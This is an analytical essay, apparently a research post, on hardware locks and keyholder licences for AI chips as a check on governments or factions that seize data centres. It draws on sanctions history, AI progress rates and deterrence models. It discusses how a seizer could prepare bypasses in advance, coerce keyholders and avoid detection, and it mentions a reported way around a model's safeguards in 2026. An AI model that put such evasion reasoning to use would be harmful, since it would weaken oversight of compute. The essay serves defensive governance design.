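Before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, Western governments had watched its troops gather for months and had drafted sanctions. The EU agreed on a first package on 23 February, after Russia recognised two breakaway regions, according to maritimes.gr's *EU restrictive measures in response to the crisis in Ukraine*. When bans on dealing with Russia's central bank followed on day 4 of the invasion, the rouble fell by almost 30% and the bank more than doubled its interest rate to 20%. Preparation and an obvious invasion cut the wait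 for serious sanctions from months to days.

ECOWAS had the same rules against unconstitutional seizures of power in 2016 and 2023, so a prior commitment can't explain why it sent troops to the Gambia and not to Niger. Senegal surrounds the Gambia on land, and about 7,000 ECOWAS troops were ready to face a Gambian army of a few thousand at most. Niger has more than 100 times the Gambia's land area. Its soldiers held the deposed president and reportedly threatened to kill him if outsiders attacked. Mali and Burkina Faso said they would treat an intervention as a declaration of war, and Nigeria's senate opposed intervening.

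ECOWAS countries can also act within hours. When soldiers tried to seize power in Benin in December 2025, Nigerian jets attacked the plotters the same day. Benin's president was still in office and asked for help, and Nigeria is next door. Foreign help is much easier to send while the old government can still request it, which it may be able to do for only a few hours.

A government's seizure of a data centre on its own soil would probably resemble Russia's seizure of Crimea more than Iraq's invasion of Kuwait. The government could claim to be enforcing its own laws, and no army would have crossed a border. If it were a great power, other states would also find it hard to coerce.

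### What research finds about sanctions and coups

In a 2015 study of sanctions meant to promote democracy, Christian von Soest and Michael Wahman found that Western governments were more likely to respond to coups than to disputed elections, and tended to sanction vulnerable regimes rather than stable ones. Megan Shannon and colleagues found the same year that other countries reacted more often when a coup overthrew a democracy or took place in a country with close international ties. Both studies cover mainly sanctions and statements. Military responses to coups are so rare that individual cases like the Gambia and Niger may be better evidence about them.

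In 2007, Gary Hufbauer and three colleagues judged that sanctions had at least partly succeeded in 34% of 204 cases since 1914. The rate was 51% when the sanctions sought a modest change in policy, but 21% when they aimed to stop a military adventure. Robert Pape had accepted only 5 of the 40 successes claimed in an earlier edition of their study, objecting that many of the others were due to force or weren't successes at all.

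Pape's standard for success is strict, since sanctions can contribute to a result without causing it alone. It is hard to settle whether sanctions work, as with the embargo on Iraq over its invasion of Kuwait. In November 1990, two former chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff urged the Senate to give the embargo more time, but the war came first, so nobody knows whether it would have worked.

Hufbauer and colleagues date sanctions only by the years in which they began and ended, so their data can't show whether a government acted in three days or three months. Even going by their more generous success rates, sanctions alone would be unlikely to make a leader give up a data centre within 60 days.

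### What outsiders could do about seized chips

The times below are rough estimates, with a weekly operating licence and a data centre that the seizer physically controls:

| Measure | When it could begin | When the chips would stop | What could defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold signatures | At the next renewal | Within 7 days | A bypass, or keyholders who give in |
| Cut foreign cloud and network access | Within hours | They wouldn't, if the models are on site | Local copies and networks |
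| Stop chip supplies and servicing | Within days | Gradually, over years | Spare parts and smuggling |
| Impose economic sanctions | Within days | Only if the leader gives in | Trade with other countries |
| Sabotage the site | Within hours if prepared, otherwise months or more | At once, perhaps briefly | Repairs and backup power |
| Attack the site | Within days if forces are nearby, otherwise months | At once | Air defences or nuclear retaliation |

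A ban on servicing would have little effect in 60 days. At the 2% yearly failure rate used earlier, the data centre would lose about 330 of its 100,000 chips in that time. Even at 10%, it would lose about 1,600. A ban on new chips would matter more to a government that planned to expand, or that kept ruining chips while trying to get past the locks.

Cutting cloud access would hurt a government that rented its AI from abroad. It would also stop whoever seized the chips from moving work to foreign data centres when their own chips locked. But the seized chips could keep running any model already stored on site.

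Of the measures considered here, only sabotage and force could stop the chips once the seizing state had bypassed their locks. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued in 2025 that states could disable a rival's dangerous AI project by means ranging from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. The target would be easy to find at first, because 100,000 chips would draw around 100 megawatts by the figures in *How to Catch a GPU*. But the seizing state could start moving the chips out. At 100 chips to a container, the whole stock would fill 1,000 containers, and if other states waited for a final diplomatic offer, they might find the building half empty. Dispersal would make a large training run harder, because training needs fast connections between chips, but the scattered chips could still run finished models.

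### The American order of June 2026

A recent case shows how quickly a government can cut off access to AI when the provider obeys. The American AI company Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Two days later, Amazon told American officials that it had found a way around the model's safeguards. According to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), officials spent hours the next day asking Anthropic to withdraw the model voluntarily, without success.

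They then made it an order, which arrived at 5.21 p.m., according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order barred all foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5, a related model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. As Fortune (2026) reported, the company had no effective way to check users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone. Users lost access to Fable by about 10 p.m., less than five hours after the order and roughly a day after Amazon's call.

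Anthropic had turned down the government that morning, so the legal order apparently made the difference. The company still thought the decision was wrong. It said that other public models could find the same software flaws. Katie Moussouris, a security executive who read Amazon's report, told Axios that the government's reaction seemed far out of proportion to it. The administration thought Anthropic hadn't taken the danger seriously.

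On 30 June, 18 days after the directive, Anthropic announced that the government had relaxed the controls. *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (Bove, 2026) reports that the company promised to let federal authorities test future models before release. If the government overreacted, it could still undo most of the harm, because nobody had destroyed a model or a chip.

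None of this shows that outsiders could stop a state that holds the chips. American officials sent a letter to a company that they could punish under American law, and the company's own staff switched the models off. Bull's *When a government you don’t answer to can switch off your AI* points out that such a letter has no force over a cluster in another jurisdiction. Bull sells clusters to customers who want that independence, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but the argument is sound.

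If the American government were the one seizing the chips, the company's quick obedience would help the government do so. An order to give the president's staff priority, or to cut off a state government that opposed him, could arrive suddenly, and the company's lawyers might have an evening to decide whether it was legal. If the chips had locks with foreign keyholders, at least some of the necessary signatures would have to come from people the order couldn't compel.

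### Agreeing on the response in advance

Besides defining a breach, governments could save weeks by agreeing before any seizure on who decides whether a breach has happened and what the response will be. For example, if a state shut inspectors out of a site for the 48 hours suggested earlier, keyholders might stop signing for that site, cloud companies might suspend that state's accounts, and chip makers might halt deliveries to it.

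Operating licences already have part of this built in, because they expire if nobody acts, and one reluctant keyholder is enough to keep the chips off under an all-of-n licence. Sanctions often work the other way round, in that the restriction ends if nobody acts. The EU's economic sanctions on Russia lapse unless all its members renew them, which they did every six months from July 2016, according to the EU Delegation to the Russian Federation's *EU restrictive measures in response to the crisis in Ukraine*. Any one member could have ended the sanctions by refusing to renew them.

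The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the usual default for UN sanctions. Any of the main parties could start a process that would restore them in 30 days unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted, so Russia and China couldn't block their return with a veto. Britain, France and Germany started this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned on schedule the next month. But the procedure sped up the response only after a party decided to start it, and by then Iran had been exceeding the deal's limits for six years.

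Automatic rules can make officials slower to admit what has happened. American law restricts aid to a country after a military coup against an elected leader. The United States paused some aid to Niger in August 2023 but didn't formally call the takeover a coup until 10 October, 76 days after it happened, partly because it wanted to keep working with Niger's army. Keyholders with valuable contracts in a country might likewise prefer to call a seizure a "temporary loss of contact". An agreement could avoid this by requiring the response to start unless a majority voted to stop it, though false alarms would then do more damage.

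There is also the problem of who would carry out the threat against a great power. Suppose a government responds only if

p × L > c,

where p is the chance that its response works, L is what it would lose if the seizure succeeded, and c is the cost of responding. Let L be 10. Against a small neighbour, p might be 0.7 and c might be 2, so the government acts. Against a nuclear-armed state, p might be 0.2 and c might be 6, so it doesn't. If breaking a public promise would itself cost the government b, it acts when p × L + b > c, and b would have to exceed 4 to change its mind. These numbers are invented, but a promise to bomb a great power's data centre would need an enormous b before anyone believed it.

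Experience mostly supports the sceptics. The United States ruled out sending troops to fight in Ukraine before Russia invaded in 2022. Even NATO's treaty lets each member decide what action it "deems necessary" when an ally is attacked.

The objection is much weaker against measures that require little sacrifice. If a keyholder loses 0.5 by refusing to sign, refusing is worthwhile even if it has only a 10% chance of working. A great power could increase that loss by threatening the keyholder's trade or security, so keyholders would need to agree beforehand on who would replace the gas, weapons or markets that one of them might lose by refusing.

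## How much is a month worth when AI advances quickly?

AI keeps improving while governments decide what to do. If locks keep a seized data centre idle for 60 days while a rival's data centres keep running, whoever seized it restarts two months behind. The faster AI is advancing, the larger the gap in capability those two months create.

### From days to lost capability

METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, measures AI progress with a "time horizon". Its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines this as the length of task that an AI agent is expected to complete with a given reliability, usually 50%. Task length is measured by the time a human expert would need. Most of the tasks involve programming, machine learning or cybersecurity.

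If the horizon doubles every T days, a rival that keeps working through a delay of d days multiplies its horizon by

2^(d/T).

METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days, or 109 days on its older set of tasks. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), the UK government's AI Security Institute put it at 4.2 months (about 128 days) for tasks that AI completes 80% of the time.

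| Doubling time | Rival's gain in 30 days | In 60 days | In 120 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 89 days | 26% | 60% | 155% |
| 109 days | 21% | 46% | 114% |
| 128 days | 18% | 38% | 92% |

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. According to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, Epoch AI estimates that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's own version of the index shows a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At those rates, scores rise by 2.3 to 2.7 points in 60 days. The gap between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released seven weeks apart, was 2.1 points.

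That difference is small compared with the index's uncertainty. Epoch AI gives GPT-5.5 a score of 158.2, with an uncertainty range of 155.4 to 165.8, which is equivalent to about nine months of progress. Some of that uncertainty probably affects all models alike, but we still can't conclude much from a single point.

Ramez Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* repeats a rule of thumb that five points on the index correspond to one doubling of the 80% horizon. By that rule, fourteen points a year would mean a doubling about every 4.3 months, close to the British figure. But the agreement isn't an independent check, because the rule comes from models that METR tested.

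### Is the trend real?

METR's tasks are cleaner than ordinary work, and a computer can score them. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are too contrived to reveal much, and that the people METR timed on them were too few and too unrepresentative.

An error in the length of the tasks affects the value of a delay less than an error in the growth rate does. If every human time is twice as long as it should be, the table above doesn't change. ErnestScribbler (2026) found in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* that a systematic error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, a possible bias that remains untested.

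Doublings of AI time horizons may not all be equally hard. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. A state that misses a doubling today may therefore lose more than one that missed a doubling when horizons were a few minutes long.

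Naam's objection is more serious here because it concerns growth. He finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon, meaning how long real tasks take people when AI can complete 80% of them, grew much more slowly between June and October than the METR trend implies. He also estimates that this horizon is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, while predictions based on the index are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively.

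OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports faster progress, but at lower success rates. In March, agents completed 23% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. By October, they completed 35% of tasks that would take four to eight hours. So at success rates of around a quarter to a third, the length of tasks agents could complete more than doubled in seven months, although researchers may also have changed which tasks they gave the agents.

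Both findings can be right. A 35% success rate may be enough for a government that wants AI to break into computer networks, because it can try many times and keep the attempts that work, but even 80% is poor if it wants AI to run the tax office.

METR updated its time horizon chart on 20 November 2026, when Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published new tests in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026). Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially, but that models do worse on tasks that need judgement. METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. A two-month delay may therefore set a seizer back a lot in hacking and much less in planning.

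### If progress has already doubled in speed

METR also spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR found the company was improving its models about twice as fast by October 2026 as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. If every leading developer had sped up like this, a 60-day delay would have roughly the effect the table gives for 120 days.

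METR attributes about 80% of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of its own AI in research. If that is right, a state with locked chips would also lose the AI assistants that speed up its researchers, and it could fall further behind even after it got the chips running.

The evidence is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of what METR found useful from the public version. Naam thinks Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors. He cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the change. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but concedes that someone who looked only at released models could see a single jump and otherwise no change in pace. OpenAI's 16.4 points a year is only 17% above Epoch's 14, so a doubling across the industry is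 far from established.

A locked-out state may also lose less than 60 days, because it can still learn from other people's research. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* assumes half of recent progress came from more computing power and half from better software. If the state could copy all the software advances, it might fall only about a month behind. That assumption is generous, because its engineers would have few chips to test ideas on and developers guard their methods. Anthropic, for example, justified its redactions partly by saying the details could help competitors.

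### A rival state and a faction at home

Suppose two states are equally close to building AI that can disable the other's military networks, and the first to build it will win. A 60-day lock on one state's chips would then decide the winner if the other state needed less than 60 days to use its lead. If one state were already a year ahead, the same lock would probably not change the outcome.

All this assumes that the rival's AI keeps improving. If the rival's chips are governed too, and the rules forbid large training runs, its models may hardly change while the seizer tries to get past the locks. The locks then delay the seizer's lead without putting the rival ahead.

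By contrast, a faction that seizes power at home faces judges, civil servants and other officers, who may have no AI comparable to the models in the captured data centre. Falling two months behind a foreign company doesn't make it harder for the faction to keep legislators out of parliament. The faction can't use its chips while they are locked, but the plotters in the earlier cases needed no extra computing power to take control.

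The faction's opponents could use an openly released model, which anyone may download and run. Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best of these models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months and 8 points. If the faction captured one of the best closed models, it would therefore still have a better model 60 days later than any its opponents could download. By about day 120, they could download one as good, if they had the chips to run it.

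Four months may be too short an estimate of that lead:

- The lag depends on the skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at 6–7 months for cyber capabilities and about 7 months for understanding photographs of furniture assembly.
- At 14 points a year, an 8-point gap would take almost seven months to close. Closed models improve in jumps, so an open model can be far behind in points soon after one of them, although the closed models passed its level only recently.
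- The comparison leaves out models that companies haven't released. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, reports that METR saw scores for three internal Anthropic models that were better than any public model. A faction that took over a developer's data centre might capture one of these.

Epoch AI earlier estimated the lag at three months and 7 points, so open models don't seem to have been closing the gap.

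If the opponents do have comparable AI, perhaps because another part of the army controls a second data centre, the contest at home becomes a close race too.

### Better methods wear the lock out

A state can also leave the governed chips locked and wait until it can do the same work on fewer chips. Suppose it has ungoverned chips equal to a tenth of the governed stock, and the computing needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of g each year. If r is the size of the governed stock divided by the ungoverned one, the state can match what the governed chips can do today after

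t = ln(r) / ln(g) years.

With r at 10, this takes about 2.1 years if efficiency triples each year, and about 0.6 years if it improves 60-fold.

Both growth rates have defenders. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the American research institute MIRI, cites a 2024 estimate by Ho and colleagues of about 3 times a year, which covers 2012 to 2023 and only the first and largest stage of training. MIRI's own analysis covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes the later stages. Its median result across capability levels is 16 times a year, and its weighted average is 60 times. For the following year, MIRI expected about 20 times, with an 80% chance that the true figure lies between 2 and 200.

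| Yearly efficiency growth | Wait with a tenth of the governed stock | Wait with a hundredth |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 months | 50 months |
| 16 times | 10 months | 20 months |
| 20 times | 9 months | 18 months |
| 60 times | 7 months | 13 months |

A state in a hurry would still break a 60-day lock, because even the shortest wait in the table is much longer than 60 days. But the waits in the table also limit how much delay a very strong lock can add. If efficiency grows 60-fold a year, a lock that would hold for five years keeps today's capability from this state for only about seven months.

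One weakness of the calculation is that it measures the state against today's governed capability, even though the keyholders can use the better methods too. If both sides improve at the same rate and their chip counts don't change, the state stays 2.1 years behind the keyholders, or 0.6 years with the faster growth. That lag may be reassuring in a race, but not if today's capability is enough to do serious harm.

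The growth rates are also very uncertain. Epoch AI thinks the computing needed for a given capability falls by a factor of several each year, possibly ten or more, but warns that different statistical assumptions could change some estimates by almost a factor of ten. Developers may also have trained later models to do well on the tests used for these estimates, which would make progress look faster than it was.

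A state with few chips also can't use every improvement. Epoch AI finds that some advances help mainly at large scale. The transformer, the design behind most current language models, gives a 10- to 50-fold gain at that scale. Epoch also suspects that most recent progress comes from better training data. If so, the state would need to obtain the data too.

### A finished model needs far fewer chips

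These waits apply to training a new model. A seizer that already has a trained model may need only a small share of the chips to be unlocked. For example, if each chip could run ten agents at once (an invented figure), 1,000 chips would run 10,000 agents day and night, or 30,000 eight-hour agent workdays a day. According to the iXBT article, OpenAI's agents did 5.7 such workdays a day for each researcher in October 2026. At that rate, 1,000 chips could support more than 5,000 researchers.

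The lock delays the use of a finished model only if the seizer can't find 1,000 working chips elsewhere, or if the keyholders have kept the seizer from getting the model. The number of locked chips is therefore a poor measure of what the seizer has lost.

### AI could shorten the response too

AI might also speed up detection and response. OpenAI's agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25% of those that involved writing code to serve models to users. Watching licence renewals and power meters and checking for missing chips looks more like monitoring, although people bypassing the controls would try to hide it, which wasn't a problem in OpenAI's training runs. Deciding whether a strange reading comes from a bypass or a broken cable takes judgement, and METR found models weaker at that.

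In the running example, the bypass takes 60 days and the response takes 40. If AI helped investigators reach an agreed finding ten days sooner, the probability of interruption would rise from 0.52 to 0.63. But the seizer can also use AI to help bypass the lock, including the captured models while the licence lasts. If that cut the bypass to 40 days, the probability would fall to 0.40, even with the faster response.

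The keyholders could use their own models to look for flaws years before a seizure. They could fix firmware quickly, but a flaw in the circuits would remain in every chip already sold. AI does little to speed up the work that took longest in past responses, such as gathering troops and political support before the war over Kuwait.

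## Does an expected delay deter an attempt?

A leader who expects the locks to hold until someone stops him may never send the troops. The locks would then have worked without anyone having to respond.

Strategists distinguish deterrence by punishment, which threatens an attacker with harm that outweighs the gain, from deterrence by denial, which convinces the attacker that the attack will probably fail. Swan, in *Traditional Deterrence, Contemporary Insecurity*, compares denial to fitting a car with cameras and leaving nothing valuable inside, so that thieves look for an easier target. Denial can also work by lowering the benefits of an attack, according to an article in War on the Rocks. A lock might do this, because chips that start working two months late may be worth less to whoever seizes them.

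A lock that only delays an attacker denies him very little unless someone can use the delay to stop him. *The Case for Deterrence by Denial* (The American Interest, 2015) contrasts denial with "tripwires", small forces meant to trigger retaliation. If the other keyholders can only impose sanctions after he bypasses the lock, it is closer to a tripwire, and any deterrence comes from the threat of punishment. Deterrence also requires the attacker to know what the defenders can do, so a secret plan to cut the data centre's power can't discourage a seizure, even though it might stop one.

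### How good do the odds have to be?

Suppose a leader gains V if the seizure succeeds and loses C if it fails. If p is his chance of success, he expects p × V from the first outcome and −(1 − p) × C from the second. The attempt is worthwhile if

p > C / (V + C).

When V is three times C, the threshold for the leader's chance of success is 0.25. In the running example, the probability of interruption is 0.52 with a 60-day bypass and 0.76 with a 90-day one. If interruption always ends the seizure, the leader has a 0.48 chance of success with the 60-day bypass, so he goes ahead. With the 90-day bypass his chance is 0.24, which is barely low enough to deter him.

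| Gain compared with loss | Lowest acceptable chance of success | 60-day bypass (0.48) | 90-day bypass (0.24) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 0.50 | Stays away | Stays away |
| 2 times | 0.33 | Tries | Stays away |
| 3 times | 0.25 | Tries | Stays away, just |
| 10 times | 0.09 | Tries | Tries |

The extra thirty days change the decision only for leaders whose gain is between about 1.1 and 3.2 times their loss. A stronger lock does not deter a leader who thinks control of advanced AI would keep him in power for life, unless the lock makes success very unlikely.

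These figures are also based on the assumption that responders who arrive in time always win. If they win only half the time, the leader's chance of success with the 90-day bypass is 0.62. An endless delay would lower it only to 0.60, because one attempt in five goes unnoticed and half of the others still succeed.

Harsher punishment can partly substitute for delay. Tripling C raises the threshold from 0.25 to 0.50, which would deter the leader even with the 60-day bypass. But a leader who fails may already expect to die in prison, so there isn't much room to increase C.

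Some leaders also have a lot to lose by doing nothing, as Castillo did when Peru's Congress was about to vote on removing him. If a leader loses B by staying within the law, the threshold falls to (C − B) / (V + C). With V still three times C and B half of C, the threshold is 0.125, and the 90-day bypass no longer deters him.

### When two rival states share the locks

In Aarne and Petrie's model of two rival blocs, cooperation holds while W × (1 − d) × p is below 1. W is the value of winning an AI race compared with cooperating, d is the risk of catastrophe, and p is the first defector's chance of winning. If W is 1.5 and d is 0.1, cooperation holds while p is below 0.74.

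This rule is nearly the same as the leader's. A bloc that defects stands to gain 0.5 and lose 1, which gives a threshold of 0.67, and the 10% risk of catastrophe raises it to 0.74. The leader whose gain was three times his loss would have a W of 4. Aarne and Petrie's blocs are much easier to deter, mainly because they have less to gain relative to what they could lose.

Aarne and Petrie chose a W of 1.5 as a compromise. They think W would be between 2 and 10 for a state that valued extra territory and resources in proportion to their size, and near 1 for a state content with its current position. With the same risk of catastrophe, the threshold is 0.56 at a W of 2 and 0.11 at a W of 10. They acknowledge this sensitivity and note that a catastrophe risk of about a third would compensate for a W of 2.

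They base the 10% risk on a 2023 survey of 2,778 machine learning researchers, in which the median respondent gave at least a 5% chance of outcomes as bad as human extinction. They reason that the risk would be higher without international coordination. That may be right, but deterrence depends on what the leaders of the two blocs believe, and those leaders may think the researchers are alarmist. The risk estimate matters less than W, since dropping it to zero only lowers the threshold from 0.74 to 0.67.

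The assumption that losing is worth nothing matters more. If losing to the other bloc were worth 0.5, half as much as cooperation, the threshold would fall from 0.74 to 0.61.

Aarne and Petrie also misstate a threshold. They write that cooperation is stable for any value of p if d is above 1/W, but their inequality gives 1 − 1/W. When W is 4, the risk of catastrophe must therefore be above 75% to guarantee cooperation, rather than above 25%. This error doesn't affect the 0.74 example.

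### Rival security forces and coups

There is little evidence on whether denial changes anyone's mind. *Deterrence through Inflicting Costs* finds that researchers know less about when denial works than about when punishment does. A review from Air University Press criticizes a study of Israel's missile and civil defences for never connecting them to an enemy's decision to abandon an attack.

Coups are a better test, because researchers can count the failed attempts as well as the successful ones. Many rulers set up presidential guards, militarised police or militias that don't take orders from the army, so that no group of officers controls all the guns. Political scientists call this counterbalancing. As with shared control of chips, a plotter needs the cooperation of people who may refuse.

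In *Preventing Coups d'état* (2018), Erica De Bruin, a political scientist at Hamilton College, found that coups are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance their military with rival forces, but that those rulers don't face fewer attempts. The odds of an attempt rise in the year after a ruler creates a new force. If plotters followed the decision rule, counterbalancing should make attempts rarer.

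De Bruin tracked security forces in 110 countries over fifty years, using more than 2,200 documents and other sources (*6+1 Questions*, 2021). But she can't show that new forces cause the extra attempts. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d'État* points out that rulers who already fear a coup may be more likely to create a new force, and De Bruin acknowledges that her data can't rule this out. The increase is also limited to new militias and intelligence services. Presidential guards and militarised police have no statistically significant effect on attempts in the following year.

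Plotters try as often as before but fail more, which is strange, because the weakest should have given up if they understood that their odds had worsened. Perhaps they misjudge the odds. Or the new forces may make officers angry enough to accept worse odds. De Bruin cited resentment as a cause in an interview, Hamilton College's *De Bruin Book Addresses Hot Topic*. Locks on chips might provoke people in a similar way.

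Researchers disagree about whether counterbalancing deters coup attempts. Powell's *Determinants of the Attempting and Outcome of Coups d'état* (2012), which covers 1961 to 2000, found that it does. Böhmelt and Pilster's *The Impact of Institutional Coup-Proofing on Coup Attempts and Coup Outcomes* (2015) found that it makes attempts less likely until a country has about two equally strong military organisations, after which the risk may rise again. Jin's *Coup-proofing* notes that the results vary with the type of force and the data researchers use to count forces. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) think the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether elite or lower-ranking officers would lead it.

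The working paper *Coups and Regimes* supports the decision rule more directly. It argues that plotters assess their prospects carefully and that the likelihood of an attempt depends greatly on its chance of success. So we can't conclude that denial never deters plotters. But anyone who expects chip locks to prevent attempts has to explain why De Bruin found no such effect from armed men who could fight back.

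De Bruin says her research covers traditional military coups, not self-coups. This gap matters because the person most able to seize a data centre is a head of government. Presidential guards normally protect such a leader, so they would be more likely to help him take the chips than to stop him, whereas the keyholders include some people who don't work for him.

De Bruin's evidence on why coups fail may be more useful for choosing keyholders. She examined 16 attempts, of which 12 failed, and found that the threat of resistance mattered much more than the difficulty of coordinating a plot across several forces. Guards and militias have a reason to resist, because a new ruler might disband them. By the same logic, the best keyholders would be those with a lot to lose if a seizure succeeded. A neighbouring country that fears the seizing state, for example, has a stronger reason not to sign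 than a company that hopes for a contract from the new rulers.

### A planner can start before the seizure

De Bruin writes that plotters who can coordinate enough beforehand may not need to move troops visibly, and can simply announce that they have taken power. A planner who knows about a chip lock can also do much of the work in advance.

Designers might measure bypass time by giving a team some locked chips and timing how long it takes to unlock them. Suppose the team needs 40 days to find a method and 20 days to apply it to the whole data centre, so the designers report a 60-day delay. A planner who buys the same chips and finds the method before sending in the troops faces a delay of only 20 days. If the alarm still comes on day 10 and the response takes 40 days, the probability of interruption falls from 0.52 to about 0.09.

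Adding thirty days to the time needed to find the method wouldn't help against this planner, who would start earlier. If the thirty days came from extra work on each seized chip, the probability of interruption would rise from 0.09 to 0.40. Even then, the planner could train more teams before the seizure. Designers who want to deter a patient planner therefore have to report how much of the delay would remain after years of preparation, which may be far less than the total.

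A lock with a known delay may thus persuade a serious planner to prepare instead of giving up. It would have more effect on a leader who acts in a hurry, as Castillo did. But he may not ask an engineer how long the bypass would take, in which case the lock would still delay him without having deterred him.

Leaders may also be too optimistic, especially if their advisers are afraid to bring bad news. Suppose ten leaders could each attempt a seizure, and each will try if they estimate the chance of success at more than 0.25. The true chance is only 0.10, and their independent estimates have a standard deviation of 0.10 around that figure. The chance that at least one of them tries is about one half. Having more leaders in a position to try makes it more likely that at least one is badly wrong.

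A leader who can order the keyholders to sign may expect no delay. A company that held a key might obey an order to sign as quickly as Anthropic obeyed the American order of June 2026. If any three of five keys are enough, and the government holds one while companies in its own country hold two more, it could have a valid licence by the evening without anyone having to tamper with the chips.

To close this route, keyholders would have to ensure that, under a k-of-n rule, a government with one key can compel no more than k − 2 of the others. If three of five signatures are required, that means only one other keyholder. The number a government can compel can change over time, because it might take over a company or replace the head of an agency years before it needs the signature.

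### What preparation costs the planner

The money, specialists and time needed for preparation probably wouldn't be enough to deter many planners. In the example where V is three times C, preparation raises the leader's chance of success from 0.48 to about 0.91. He would be willing to pay up to 1.7 times C for that improvement, and a small laboratory is unlikely to cost a state nearly that much.

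The risk of discovery is a better deterrent than the delay. If the other keyholders stop the plan when they discover it, and the leader then loses C as he would from a failed seizure, preparing is worthwhile for him only if the chance of discovery is below about 47%. At the leak rate assumed earlier, 0.1% per person per month, a team of 20 working for two years has a 38% chance of at least one leak, and a team of 50 has a 70% chance. So the risk is worth taking with the smaller team but not with the larger one. But the Soviet bioweapons program Biopreparat kept tens of thousands of people quiet for years, so a small team's chance of a leak might be much lower than 38%.

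Aarne and Petrie expect intelligence agencies to identify who would have a motive to attack the locks and then try to find out what those people are planning. A warning before any troops move would be especially valuable, because the other keyholders could still shorten licences or demand inspections.

But a state can have honest reasons to study how to break a lock, such as checking that its rivals can't. Aarne and Petrie propose giving sample devices to security researchers and asking intelligence agencies to try to compromise the production process. This would help keyholders find flaws first, but it would also give a state experience in breaking the locks and an excuse for having a team that does it. With that excuse, the state might lose much less than C if other governments discovered the team.

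A faction would find it harder to prepare in secret, because it might have to borrow specialists and equipment from laboratories run by people outside the plot, any of whom could report it to the government. An expected delay would therefore probably deter a group of generals more than it would deter a rival state with its own chip laboratories.

The planner also can't be sure how long the bypass will take. Suppose it takes 115 days unless the chips have a flaw that cuts it to 5. If the planner thinks the chance of such a flaw is one in twenty, his chance of success is about 0.24, and he doesn't make the attempt. If he thinks it is one in two, his chance of success is 0.60, and he does. Uncertainty therefore deters him only if he believes such flaws are rare.

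Testing can remove this uncertainty. A planner who buys a few of the chips and finds the flaw knows he can get through in 5 days, whatever the designers believe. Keyholders could restore some of his doubt by updating the firmware often, because he then couldn't be sure last year's method would still work on the day of the seizure. Updates wouldn't help if the flaw was in the circuits.

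## Can the locks provoke a seizure or worsen a crisis?

A leader who doubts he could get past the locks might take the chips before anyone installs them. Once installed, the locks could also push people to act early. A government may fear that its licence is about to run out, and foreign air forces may have only a few weeks when bombing a data centre would still help.

### Taking the chips before the locks arrive

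In 1995, the political scientist James Fearon asked why states fight wars when a deal beforehand would leave both sides better off. One of his answers was the commitment problem. A state that is growing stronger can promise not to exploit its future strength, but nothing will force it to keep that promise. Its declining rival may therefore fight a preventive war while it can still win. In 2006, Robert Powell traced several kinds of war to large, rapid shifts in power. The rising state can offer its rival concessions to keep the peace, but if the shift is sudden, it may not have enough to offer in time.

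With governed chips, the declining power is a government that can use its country's data centres freely today but will soon need other people's signatures. In a simplified version of Powell's condition, it seizes the chips early if

(p₁ − p₂) × V > x.

Here p₁ is its chance of success before the locks are installed, p₂ is its chance afterwards, and V is the value of success. x is the most that the other keyholders can give it before installation. Their promises to give more later don't count, because they could break those promises once the locks were on.

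Suppose V is 10, p₁ is 0.9, and p₂ is 0.48, the chance calculated earlier for a 60-day bypass. The government then loses 4.2 by waiting. If the others can offer only 1, in money or access to their AI models, the government does better by moving now. But if they install the locks in seven stages that each lower its chance by 0.06, the government loses only 0.6 per stage, and the others can compensate it for each stage in turn.

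Installation would normally be gradual, because locked chips would take years to replace unlocked ones and most governments would have to agree to the locks first. A firmware update that locked existing chips overnight would be more dangerous. It would also be more dangerous if a chip-making country forced locks on its customers, or if a president signed an agreement over his generals' objections, because the people losing power wouldn't have consented.

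Tightening the locks could also provoke a seizure. If keyholders announce that they will switch from three-month licences to weekly ones because a government looks unstable, a faction has a reason to act while its chips still hold a three-month licence. Keyholders could instead set the dates years ahead, for example by scheduling weekly licences around every election. The switch would then not imply suspicion of anyone, though plotters could plan around the dates.

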